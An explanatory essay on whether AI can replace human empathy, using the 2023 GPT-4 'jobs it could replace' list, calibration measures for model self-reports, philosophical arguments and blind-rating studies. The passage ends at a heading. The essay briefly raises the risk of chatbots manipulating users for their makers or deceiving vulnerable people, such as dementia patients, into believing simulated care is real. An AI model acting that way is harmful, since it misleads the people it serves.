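# Can AI replace human traits such as empathy, and can models' accounts of their own abilities be trusted?

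## The 2023 list and the terms of the question

Empathy, in everyday use, is the capacity to understand what another person feels, to share the feeling and to care about the person who has it. Language models are computer systems that learn to predict text and can then generate it. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of how models represent users' emotions, points out that companies now deploy them in mental health support and peer counselling. Whether an AI system can do for people what another person's empathy does is therefore a practical question. A language model will also describe its own abilities to any user who asks. The second question is how far to believe such self-reports, meaning any statements a model makes about its own abilities, conduct, character or internal states.

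A table of twenty jobs raised both questions in March 2023. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, unveiled a new model, GPT-4, on 14 March, according to Fortune (2023). Within a day or two, people were sharing a screenshot in which GPT-4 listed jobs it could "potentially replace", each with the human trait it would replace. The list paired "customer service representative" with "communication and empathy".

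### The list

It is unclear who first typed the request. The earliest dated post is by Rowan Cheung, a machine learning engineer; Zee News, in *New Chatbot 'GPT-4' To Take Away Your Jobs?*, reproduces it with the date 15 March. Bhati (2023), in *Can AI replace your job?*, credits another Twitter user, Prashanth Rangaswamy, whose post DNA India dates to 16 March. Hinkley (2023), in *GPT-4 claims it could 'potentially replace' paralegals*, credits Said Bashin, who posted on LinkedIn. The reports that credit Cheung and Rangaswamy give the same twenty jobs in the same order, so people were probably sharing a single screenshot.

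DNA India quotes the user's request with its typing errors: "Name 20 jobs that GOT-4 replace", followed by "Turn it into a chart form with Number, Job and Human trait replace." Much of what made the table striking was already in that request. The user assumed that jobs would be replaced, set the number at twenty and required a human trait for each.

| No. | Job | Human trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data entry clerk | Speed and accuracy |
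| 2 | Customer service representative | Communication and empathy |
| 3 | Proofreader | Attention to detail |
| 4 | Paralegal | Research and organisation |
| 5 | Bookkeeper | Mathematical skills |
| 6 | Translator | Language proficiency |
| 7 | Copywriter | Creativity and writing |
| 8 | Market research analyst | Analytical skills |
| 9 | Social media manager | Content creation and curation |
| 10 | Appointment scheduler | Time management |
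| 11 | Telemarketer | Persuasion and communication |
| 12 | Virtual assistant | Multitasking and organisation |
| 13 | Transcriptionist | Listening and typing skills |
| 14 | News reporter | Fact-checking and writing |
| 15 | Travel agent | Planning and coordination |
| 16 | Tutor | Knowledge and teaching |
| 17 | Technical support analyst | Troubleshooting and problem-solving |
| 18 | Email marketer | Writing and targeting |
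| 19 | Content moderator | Critical thinking and judgement |
| 20 | Recruiter | Interviewing and assessment |

Bhati prints the jobs and traits as two separate lists, and the pairing above matches them in the order they appear. These pairs agree with the rows that other journalists report, such as the paralegal row that Hinkley describes.

Cheung's caption, "20 jobs that GPT-4 will replace, written by GPT-4", was firmer than "potentially". The Business Standard reported in *ChatGPT's successor GPT-4 lists twenty jobs it can 'potentially replace'* that his post passed 2.8 million views within days. The British legal press, the Indian government's AI portal IndiaAI and the New Zealand broadcaster Newshub also covered the story. Many readers objected to particular rows. One wrote that a news reporter has to see what happened before describing it. A man who tutored for two colleges was certain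 that AI would not replace tutors. Daniele Pelleri, an entrepreneur, asked more generally, "how accurate is GPT -4's self-assessment on job displacement?"

A journalist had tried something similar a month earlier, in February, and got a much more guarded answer. *We asked ChatGPT which jobs it thinks it will replace* (Pringle, 2023) describes a reply from ChatGPT, then running on an older model, that disclaimed any ability to predict the future. The reply listed kinds of work that might "become automated or streamlined", including data entry, customer service, translation and report writing. It also contained the sentence "I do not have emotions or personal feelings". In March, OpenAI's newer model put empathy in a column of replaceable traits. Whether the two outputs conflict depends on what "replace" means.

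### Traits, tasks, jobs and what it means to replace them

The table treats a trait, a task and a job as a unit, but the US Department of Labor separates them. *Customer Service Representatives*, a profile for job seekers on the department's My Next Move site, lists empathy as one of six traits that suit people to the work, alongside optimism, self-control, social orientation, cooperation and dependability. It lists the tasks separately: talking to customers about products, taking orders, cancelling accounts, getting the details of complaints, keeping records, and checking that someone has made the changes needed to resolve a problem.

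Empathy helps with an angry complaint but does little for record-keeping. A system that handled every complaint well could still leave much of the job undone, and a system with no empathy could take over a fair share of it. The reader who objected to "news reporter" had found a similar gap, since "fact-checking and writing" leaves out being there when something happens.

Jobs can also disappear without any system doing the whole of one. Allyn Robins, a consultant who spoke to Newshub about GPT-4, expected some people to lose their jobs because a tool that speeds up tasks lets fewer people produce basically the same result. On that account ten representatives become six, and the remaining six still do everything on the Labor Department's list. Nothing in this shows that the software has the traits of the four who left. (Whether the twenty jobs were in fact replaceable is a matter for performance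 data, which the list did not contain.)

Journalists who covered the story read the trait column in different ways. Hinkley took it to show traits that GPT-4 "can replicate", Bhati traits that it can replace, and IndiaAI simply the traits that humans need for the jobs. Behind the confusion are three things that "replace" could mean:

- **Same output.** The system produces what the person would have produced.
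- **Same effect.** The people on the receiving end are as well off as they would have been with the person.
- **The trait itself.** The system has the quality that the word names.

The choice between these hardly matters for the data entry clerk. A correctly typed invoice number is the same whoever typed it, and speed just means finishing soon.

Empathy is different. Suppose an airline loses a suitcase that held letters from a passenger's late mother. A model may well generate exactly the message that a good representative would have sent. That message may still comfort the passenger less, because she may care whether anybody at the airline read her complaint and was sorry. Nobody can tell from the message alone whether the system that generated it has any concern for her. A tired representative, meanwhile, may be sincerely sorry and still write three stiff lines that make her feel worse.

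ChatGPT's denial that it has emotions contradicts the March table only if "replace" means having the trait. If it means producing the same output or effect, a system without feelings might replace empathy in customer service, and finding out would require evidence about customers.

### Four things called empathy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Researchers have since applied it to a wide range of phenomena. Four of them matter for AI, and one example can illustrate all four, in which Tom loses his job and writes to his friend Maya.

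**Cognitive empathy** is working out what another person feels and why. For example, Maya gathers from Tom's message that he is less worried about money than about having to tell his father.

**Affective empathy** is feeling something in response to another person's feeling. Maya's mood sinks as she reads, and she knows this is because of Tom. That awareness distinguishes empathy from emotional contagion, as when someone in a panicking crowd starts to panic and takes the panic to be their own.

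**Empathic concern**, which many philosophers call sympathy, is caring about another person's well-being and being moved to help. Maya wants things to go better for Tom, so she gives up her Saturday to work on his applications with him.

**Perceived empathy** is how empathic a reply seems to its recipient or to a judge. Tom reads Maya's answer and feels understood. A stranger who saw only their two messages could also rate the empathy in her answer.

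These reactions can occur separately. A swindler who saw that Tom was ashamed would have cognitive empathy without any warmth. Cognitive empathy does not even require imagining oneself in Tom's place, since the encyclopedia counts the mere inference that somebody with a diagnosis of depression feels sad. Concern can arise without any matching emotion, from a detached recognition that someone is in need. Affective empathy can also fail to produce concern. People whose work constantly exposes them to others' misery sometimes stop responding to it, and someone overwhelmed by another's pain may think only of escaping their own distress. In ordinary life, the reactions tend to occur together. A mourner at the funeral of a friend's child may catch the sadness of the people around them, imagine how the close relatives feel, sympathise with their loss and be distressed at having to attend. This is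 probably one reason why early researchers tended not to distinguish the reactions. Psychologists who build questionnaires now treat cognitive and affective empathy as at least partly separable, as *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)* explains.

Perceived empathy differs from the others because it describes the recipient's experience and leaves open what, if anything, goes on in the sender. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes when introducing the term that a language model can generate text that reads as caring while working purely as a text predictor. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) describes an experiment that varied cognitive and affective empathy separately and had people rate both. When affective empathy was minimal, raising cognitive empathy from minimal to medium led people to perceive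 more affective empathy too, but raising it to the maximum had no significant effect. People may therefore credit a system with feeling partly because it appears to understand.

*From Encoding to Generation* defines affective empathy as the capacity to generate a response that fits the other person's state. This definition works for engineers, but it leaves out the feeling that psychologists consider central to the term. A model meets it if its replies are suitable, so a finding that a model has affective empathy in this sense does not show whether the model feels anything.

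### How developers make a chat model

Chat models such as GPT-4 are built in several stages, each of which can change what a model outputs about itself. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At this stage the model only continues text, so if somebody overwhelmed at work sends it a message, it may continue that message instead of replying, because, as an explainer from the University of New Mexico puts it, "nobody told it this was a conversation". Developers then train it further on example conversations and on people's judgements of its replies, until it answers as an assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the company's published guidelines for its models' behaviour, describes them as designed to play only one participant in a conversation, the assistant. Some developers also train for personality. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic, the developer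 of the Claude models, on the "character training" it introduced with Claude 3 to encourage traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness. The last stage is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator (the business deploying the model) places before the conversation and that users normally do not see. Since the operator's instructions and the user's can conflict, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for ranking them. An operator can use the system prompt to give the model a name, a manner and a claimed specialism, none of which has to reflect what the model can do.

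### Three tests of a self-report

Pelleri's question about accuracy is too imprecise to answer as it stands. A capability is what a system demonstrably does under stated test conditions, and a self-report can be right or wrong about it in more than one way. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on coding tasks before attempting them, then scored the estimates with two measures that also apply to many other kinds of task.

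**Level accuracy** is whether a stated rate of success matches the true rate. If the average prediction minus the true rate is positive, the model is overconfident. Suppose a model faces ten tasks. It predicts a 90% chance of success on each of six tasks and solves five of them. It predicts 70% on each of the other four and solves one. Its average prediction is (6 × 90% + 4 × 70%) ÷ 10 = 82%, but it solves only 60% of the tasks, so it is overconfident by 22 percentage points. Most of the excess comes from the four harder tasks, where it predicted 70% and achieved 25%.

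**Order accuracy** is whether the tasks that a model rates as more likely to succeed do succeed more often. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. In the example there are six successes and four failures, hence 24 pairs to compare:

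| Prediction for the success | Prediction for the failure | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The total is 19 points out of 24, an AUROC of about 0.79. The model's predictions are overconfident, but they are still useful to someone deciding which tasks to give it. Lowering every prediction by 0.22 would bring the average to exactly 60% without changing the AUROC, because the order would stay the same. A model that predicted 0.6 for all ten tasks would have a perfect average but an AUROC of only 0.5.

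**Self-specific knowledge** is a model's knowledge of how it differs from AI assistants in general. Good scores on level and order do not establish it. Suppose a different model were asked to predict the first model's results on the same ten tasks, and also gave 0.9 to the six and 0.7 to the four. It would score the same 0.79, and the simplest explanation would be that both models could tell easy tasks from hard ones. To show self-specific knowledge, a model must predict its own results better than a well-informed outsider can.

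These tests can check very little in GPT-4's table. It contains no probabilities and, as Hinkley noticed, no dates, so there is no level to check. Nothing indicates that the numbers from 1 to 20 rank the jobs by likelihood. The only ordering is between jobs on the list and jobs off it, and one person Newshub quoted objected that the model "forgot Coder". As for self-specific knowledge, the list covers all four kinds of work that ChatGPT had named to Pringle in February, before GPT-4 was public. Two models might well produce similar lists because they have similar strengths, or because they are repeating what people had already written about chatbots and work.

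## Whether empathy requires feeling

Suppose ChatGPT's disclaimer of February 2023 was right and chat models have no emotions, though a model's own denial cannot establish this. Most philosophers and psychologists who write about AI and empathy either accept this for present systems or set the question aside. Some think a system without feelings cannot provide something patients and friends need, while others think it could still do them much the same good.

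### An obstacle in principle

The firmest case against replacement comes from medicine. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, conclude that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They allow that AI may become good at cognitive empathy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Empathy improves medical care because patients sense that the clinician is following their emotions as they speak.
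2. To follow a patient's emotions in this way is to be moved to imagine her particular situation, with the aim of helping her. Inferring her state from her behaviour is something else.
3. AI systems can only infer, by applying rules and representations of cases, and they have no motive to help.
4. AI systems therefore cannot empathise, and better engineering would not change this.
5. A system that merely seems to empathise either misleads patients or, if they know what it is, probably does not bring the benefits in premise 1.

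Conclusion: AI cannot acceptably replace a clinician's empathy.

The first premise draws on clinical research. Patients tend to start with emotional hints, such as saying anxiously that a headache keeps coming back, and give the rest of their history only if the doctor seems to notice. They follow only about half of medical recommendations, but follow more when they trust a doctor who seems to share their worries. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they heard their diagnosis later sought treatment and support groups more actively.

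The three philosophers do not quite require the clinician to feel some of the patient's distress. Replying to the charge that they merely restate an old puzzle about qualia (the felt quality of experience), they write that only the patient needs such states. The giver of empathy must instead be an emotional being who attends to the patient and wants to help. This fits poorly with their earlier emphasis on "experienced" empathy. In *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, published in The Conversation, a philosopher takes the stricter view that genuine empathy requires feeling what the other person's emotions are like. So even people who deny that AI can empathise disagree about whether the empathiser has to feel anything.

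The clinical research cannot support the whole argument, because it concerns perceived empathy. Patients disclosed more and coped better when they *sensed* that a doctor was with them. If a system with no motives could produce the same impression, these studies would give no reason to expect patients to give worse histories or skip more prescriptions. Montemayor and colleagues answer that such a system would help only by accident, since it has no intention of helping. But a smoke alarm has no such intention either, and it does not wake a household by accident. Their answer is stronger for unusual cases, where a worried doctor may ring a patient on a Friday evening about something that no protocol covers. However, how often a system would miss such things is a question for trials, not an obstacle in principle.

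Two recent replies question the definition of empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a protocol for a literature review, notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. An AI system could plausibly meet this definition, and requiring it to feel would be stricter than the profession's own standard. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* proposes a new definition because people report feeling cared for by systems that lack the emotional experience central to the traditional one. Both replies are fair, but changing the definition will not satisfy a patient who wants her doctor to care about her.

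*Why care resists coding* restates the case against replacement and adds an argument that does not depend on feeling. Clinicians, unlike software, are answerable for what they do within the relationship. A doctor who brushes off a frightened patient can be made to explain herself, and can apologise. The objection applies mainly to systems that take over work with patients, and leaves room for tools that support a clinician who remains responsible.

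### The cost of caring

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, finds the worth of empathy in what people give up to provide it. She made the argument in a 2023 article, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, with Perry among them, set out the steps more fully:

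1. People have limited time and emotional energy, and they often avoid empathising when they can.
2. They therefore spend empathy selectively, favouring people close to them.
3. When somebody does empathise, the recipient learns that she matters to that person.
4. A chatbot's reply costs it essentially nothing, and it would respond as warmly to anyone else.

Conclusion: a chatbot's empathy cannot show the recipient that she matters to it.

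When Maya gives up her Saturday to help with Tom's job applications, he gets better applications and also learns something about Maya. A chatbot could improve the applications too, so the argument shows only that Tom would miss learning about Maya. Rubin and colleagues accept that AI replies may have some benefits, and they expect AI to be more useful to patients who want practical tools than to those who want human connection. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) similarly distinguishes mental health therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where feeling cared for correlates with better health, from care assistants, which may only need to be helpful.

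Perry has since argued more specifically, in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), that genuine empathy changes what the recipient expects about closeness and future commitment. Tom values the Saturday partly as evidence that Maya will still be around in six months, when his savings have run out. A chatbot will be available then too, at any hour, so availability cannot be all he wants. He wants someone who would put herself out for him again. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder appeared to make. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

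Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, dispute the link between cost and worth. They cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic, and more likely to hug a member of another group. The people they hugged, Tagesson and Stenseke suggest, would hardly find the hug less genuine on learning this. That seems right, but the huggers still chose to walk up to a stranger, and believing that empathy is unlimited does not make an afternoon any longer. Their other proposal is an algorithm tuned to one person, which would treat that person as more important than anybody else. This would answer the complaint that a chatbot is equally warm to everyone. It would not obviously answer the complaint about commitment, because the system would have been just as devoted to whoever else had opened the account. (A parent would also have loved a different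 child, so being replaceable in this sense cannot be fatal on its own. The parent does lose sleep over the actual one.)

A harder case for Perry is a helpline worker at the end of a night shift who reads the recommended sentences from a card. Her energy is limited, but she is on the phone because she was scheduled to be, and she would read the same sentences to the next caller, so this caller learns almost nothing about his own importance. By the third premise, her empathy fails nearly as badly as the chatbot's. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) distinguishes caring about someone from caring behaviour, which meets a person's needs whether or not the provider cares, and notes that an explicit contract makes the transaction easier to see. It also suggests that a sophisticated simulation could sometimes do more good than real empathy expressed badly.

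Perry could reply that the worker is free to put down the card and stay on the line after her shift ends, and that callers can hear the difference. That is true of some workers in some jobs. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* blames the health system for preventing clinicians from being human, and recommends less paperwork and longer consultations. Perry's argument therefore favours human staff only where they can still influence how much time and effort they give.

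### The case for empathic AI

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, decline to debate whether AI can really empathise. They had disagreed with one another in the past about the value of empathy itself; one of the four, Paul Bloom, wrote a book called *Against Empathy*. Their argument is about recipients:

1. People who perceive empathy in a reply can feel heard and cared for, which is good for them.
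2. AI can generate such replies reliably, without tiring and with less favouritism than people show.
3. People can benefit from the replies even if they believe that the empathy is simulated.

Conclusion: AI expressions of empathy could improve human welfare, provided that users know where they come from.

The support for the second premise is weak. The four tested ChatGPT themselves, using prompts based on classic psychology experiments, and found that it expressed empathy equally for different groups and that this empathy did not decline over time. Informal testing of one chatbot cannot establish that AI in general lacks bias. Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, warn that cultural bias in training data could direct more empathy to people who already receive plenty.

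To support the third premise, Inzlicht and colleagues compare chatbots with television characters, who move viewers despite being fictional. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a viewer can cry over a character without needing the character to know the viewer exists. Research they cite supports the premise better, since it found that people felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in another person.

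Much of this case rests on the same property that Perry criticises. Both sides agree that AI empathy takes little effort and goes to everyone alike. Whether that is a fault depends on the relationship. A nurse who comforted only patients of her own religion would be doing her job badly, while favouritism is a large part of what people want from a friend. Inzlicht and colleagues concede that recipients may feel most cared for when someone makes an effort specifically for them. They also worry that a chatbot could validate a user's wish to exploit a partner, or manipulate users to serve its maker's interests.

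Landes and Everett describe the optimistic position as a claim that AI empathy is "better than nothing". They accept that it might improve on what exhausted or prejudiced people now provide, but object that it turns empathy into a product and loneliness into a design problem. They would rather use AI to train people, for instance by having a model act as a patient in role-play exercises. Their objection could hold even if every user were better off, because it concerns what a society comes to think empathy is for.

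### Benefits that depend on a false belief

Shteynberg, Halpern, Perry, Montemayor, Fairweather and five others ask the remaining question in the title of their 2024 letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* The question is hardest to answer when a recipient believes that the system cares about her and feels better as a result.

A widow whose son has stopped writing might sleep and eat better if a neighbour forged letters from him. Those benefits would be real and measurable, but she might lose them when she found out. She would also lack what she valued most about the letters, which was that her son was thinking of her. Similarly, a patient might give a chatbot a full history because she thinks it is worried about her. She would be wrong to think it cared, although a correct diagnosis would still be a benefit on any account.

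Producing benefits in this way may still be wrong. Montemayor and colleagues discuss people with dementia who might believe that simulated empathy is real. In earlier work on robot pets, one of the three had argued that such deception violates respect for persons seriously enough to require other remedies for loneliness, such as supervised visits from real animals. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more permissive. It holds that a system that pretends to care is deceptive and therefore problematic, unless a large enough gain outweighs the deception. The widow's sleep would count toward justifying the deception on this view, but not on the stricter one.

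Many users may not believe that chatbots feel empathy. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all the participants described chatbot empathy as a programmed simulation. They judged what the chatbot expressed separately from what went on inside it, and most said human empathy differs because it involves sharing feelings and caring. People may respond to a chatbot differently from how they describe it to an interviewer. Still, the objection that chatbot empathy deceives users is weak when a user understands the system and likes it anyway. It remains strong for people who cannot understand the system and for products that encourage users to think the chatbot feels empathy.

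When users know they are dealing with an AI, the opposing camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Inzlicht and colleagues say that deploying empathic AI without transparency is dishonest and manipulative. Montemayor and colleagues accept that a competent patient might use an AI system as a "smart journal" to reflect on her feelings. They object to calling this empathy because they fear that health systems short of money would use the name to justify fewer hours of human care. They also doubt that it would bring the clinical benefits of empathy, though they say research would have to test this.

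### What each position predicts

The positions lead to different predictions. The authors state some of those below, and the others follow from their premises.

| Position | If a label identifies the reply as AI | After long use | When people can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care needs an attentive, emotional being (Montemayor and colleagues) | Clinical benefits shrink | Patients and hospitals expect less human empathy | Frightened or grieving patients want a person |
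| Empathy signals commitment (Perry; Rubin and colleagues) | The reply loses value, as does a human message that AI has edited | The need for human connection remains | People seeking connection want a person; those seeking practical tools mind less |
| Perceived empathy helps (Inzlicht and colleagues) | Some benefit survives | Acceptance grows with good experiences; loneliness could fall or worsen | Left open |
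| Attitudes to AI can change (Tagesson and Stenseke) | The loss of value fades as systems become more personal | Users increasingly perceive the care as genuine | More people accept AI |

Early results are mixed. British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports that people rated identical replies higher when they thought a human had written them, whereas Festor (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found that wording mattered more than who people thought the author was. *Do people want empathy from AI?* reports that participants mostly chose human empathy but rated AI empathy higher when they did choose it.

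If people rated a reply lower when it was labeled as AI, that would fit both Perry's view and Montemayor's, so it would not show which is right. Comparing a careless human reply with a careful one is more informative, because both come from someone who can feel and only the effort differs. Perry's experiments on effort make this kind of comparison, and they suggest that effort matters even between humans. They do not rule out that feeling matters too.

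*Empathy and the Human-Moment Gaps of AI Chatbots* (2026) makes the bleakest forecast about long-term use, predicting that simulated empathy will gradually displace human empathy in individuals, relationships and organisations. Shastry, Fernandes and Gray (2025) state their forecast in their title, *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*. Inzlicht and colleagues list the same danger as a risk, warning that people who get used to tireless empathy may come to find their friends' empathy grudging. To test this, researchers would have to track how users treat and feel about other people, as well as how they feel about the chatbot.

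A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list can show whether AI empathy is better than nothing. To test whether it replaces what Montemayor and his co-authors want to protect, a trial would have to compare the chatbot with clinicians who have enough time to listen.

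## Human and AI replies compared for empathy

Comparing a chatbot with an unhurried clinician is slow and expensive, so many researchers compare written replies instead. They collect short accounts of personal problems, get replies to each from people and from a language model, and ask judges to rate the replies without telling them who wrote which, so any difference in the ratings has to come from the text. This method measures perceived empathy, and the judge is often someone who does not have the problem.

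An early study, *Comparing physician and Artificial Intelligence chatbot responses to patient questions* (Ayers and colleagues, 2023), took questions that verified physicians had answered on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs and had ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, answer them too. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports that medical professionals who did not know the source preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 cases and judged ChatGPT more empathic. But ChatGPT's answers were much longer, and the physicians were writing to strangers on a public forum, probably between other tasks. The study therefore compares ChatGPT with what doctors happened to post, and is much weaker evidence of how empathic doctors are with their own patients.

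### Blind ratings

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared AI with stronger human writers. They wrote ten first-person accounts, five of bad experiences and five of good ones. Ten people recruited online replied to every account. A panel of graduate students and research assistants then ranked these writers by compassion, and the first two experiments used only the top five writers' replies. For the other two experiments, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis helpline wrote the replies. The AI replies came from a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and the researchers used all of them. Judges rated each reply's compassion on a five-point scale, then picked the better reply in each pair.

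In the first experiment, 54 judges rated GPT-4's replies 4.08 on average and the selected writers' replies 3.50, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations (d = 0.73). GPT-4's lead was much larger for bad experiences (0.85 points) than for good ones (0.32). Judges who did not know the source picked GPT-4's reply over the crisis responders' 74% of the time on average.

The crisis responders are trained to help people over the telephone, where they can hear a voice shake, ask another question or wait. Those skills don't help them write one paragraph to somebody who will never answer, so the responders may be a weaker comparison for AI than they seem. Judges rated the selected lay writers no less compassionate than the responders, perhaps only because the task gave the responders little chance to use their training.

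Other studies have used different writers, models and problems. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had both freelancers with a background in psychology and three models reply to 101 Reddit posts. In the experiment in *Empathy on Demand* (2026), GPT-4o, lay people and mental health professionals wrote supportive replies to victims of verbal harassment, and 431 participants rated how well the replies took the victim's perspective.

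| Comparison | Human writers | Model | Average for AI | Average for humans | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, first experiment: compassion | Selected lay writers | GPT-4 | 4.08 | 3.50 | 0.73 |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues: empathy | Freelancers with a psychology background | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.18 | 3.71 | 0.39 |
| Same | Same | Llama 3.1 | 4.14 | 3.71 | 0.37 |
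| Same | Same | Qwen2.5 | 4.20 | 3.71 | 0.45 |
| *Empathy on Demand*: perspective-taking | Mental health professionals | GPT-4o | 4.95 | 4.23 | 0.53 |
| Same | Lay people | GPT-4o | 4.95 | 4.11 | 0.62 |

Festor and colleagues found a similar pattern for relationship advice in two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants. Readers rated the AI advice higher on overall quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy, which is close to empathic concern.

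Desmond Ong and colleagues review this research in *AI-Generated Empathy*. Ong's co-authors include Inzlicht and Perry, who disagree about what AI empathy is worth but evidently agree about the ratings. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 pooled effect sizes favoured AI, with an average of 0.54. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would then be rated as more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. A separate review of medical studies by Howcroft and colleagues (2025) found an AI advantage in 13 of 15 studies.

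So the advantage is consistent but moderate, and human writers still produce many of the better replies. It is also specific to the models tested. Papers published in 2026 still tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-32b, and developers may since have trained their models to write quite differently.

### What the better-rated replies contain

Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the wording. They checked each reply for ten "tactics", such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing the person's message, giving advice or sharing a similar experience. The models usually opened by paraphrasing and validating, sometimes added sympathy or encouragement, and then gave advice and information. That sequence appeared in 88% to 92% of the models' replies and 61% of the freelancers'.

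The models never described experiences of their own, which they would have had to invent. About 17% of the freelancers' replies described personal experiences, as did 68% of a second sample, taken from popular Reddit comments. A stranger who writes "my dad died last spring too" offers something the models' replies lacked, but the models' replies to the first set of posts still got higher ratings than the freelancers'.

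*AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support*, a July 2026 announcement from the University of Manchester and Durham University, describes five studies with 1,233 participants. The studies compared messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages from people, in response to everyday situations such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. When the situation involved anger or fear, participants found the AI messages more supportive, and the AI messages also left them feeling more positive. AI and human messages worked equally well for sadness. The models almost always offered validation, but the research suggests that this does not explain their advantage.

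The researchers then added or removed sentences that acknowledged the person's feelings, but this did not change how helpful people found the messages. Specific, practical suggestions did, whether a person or a model had written them. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, a preprint that seems to describe an earlier stage of the same research, reports 196 participants in the test of acknowledging feelings and 188 in the test of practical advice. The universities' announcements give no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much of the AI replies' lead comes from practical advice.

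Advice alone cannot be the whole difference, since Gueorguieva and colleagues found it in 89% of the freelancers' replies as well. The kind of advice may matter more. Belén López-Pérez, one of the Manchester researchers, says that a person might typically suggest a walk or a cup of tea, while a chatbot tends to set out a breathing technique step by step. This could also explain why AI had no lead for sadness: a breathing exercise may calm someone who is frightened, but there is not much to be done, step by step, about a loss. (That explanation is a guess, and the announcements do not test it.)

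Sarah Walker, a co-author at Durham, points out that people do more than give such advice: "We don't just suggest the walk, we go on it." A comparison of messages doesn't measure whether a friend who suggests a walk then turns up for it.

### Length, effort and single messages

Length does not explain why the freelancers in Gueorguieva's experiment got lower ratings than Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The freelancers wrote 234 words on average, the same as GPT-4 Turbo, while Llama 3.1 averaged 147 and Qwen2.5 averaged 166. Readers may take length for care, so the longer AI replies are a fair objection to the comparison with physicians. Length may add to the AI advantage in other experiments too, so it is worth controlling for. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), for instance, requires the judge to adjust for length before naming a winner.

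A better objection is that the people who write the human replies have little reason to try hard, since they earn a small fee to console an imaginary stranger. *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing* reports a direct test of this, part of a project with 3,740 participants. The task was reappraisal, which means finding a less distressing way to see a situation. GPT-4 did better than trained humans, and the researchers then offered the human writers incentives to see whether more effort would close the gap. They concluded that the gap came from skill. Li, Herderich and colleagues dropped that claim from the title of a later version, *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*. In any case, payment can make a writer try harder without making her care, and reappraisal is only one part of comforting someone.

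If the gap is one of skill, people may be able to narrow it. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people offer support to a language model that played someone in trouble, over 2,904 conversations, and found that such practice helps. Human scores in blind ratings therefore reflect how well untrained people write comforting messages today, and could rise with practice.

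Judging single messages is a more serious limitation. A judge who reads one reply cannot tell that it follows a template. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad week at work, then a row with her sister, then a health scare may notice by the third reply that it always begins by repeating her story back to her. *SENSE-7* (2025) comes closer to this kind of use. Its 109 users rated their own longer conversations with an AI, 695 in total. Their empathy ratings varied a great deal from person to person and fell when the AI lost track of the conversation or did not meet the user's expectations, neither of which can happen in a polished opening message.

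The last problem is that bystanders may not want what the sufferer wants. Some experiments have asked the recipients instead. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), *AI can help people feel heard*, participants described a complicated situation of their own and each received a reply from a human or an AI. According to Wenger and colleagues' summary, the AI replies made people feel more heard and better understood. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 people, some of whom interacted with real human or AI supporters. People worried less about being judged after support from an AI, and this improved their well-being.

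Raveendhran and Foulk also found that AI did well partly because people expected so little empathy from it. That advantage may fade as users come to expect sympathetic replies from chatbots. Still, the recipients' ratings show that AI replies impress the people who receive them, not only bystanders.

### The effect of an AI label

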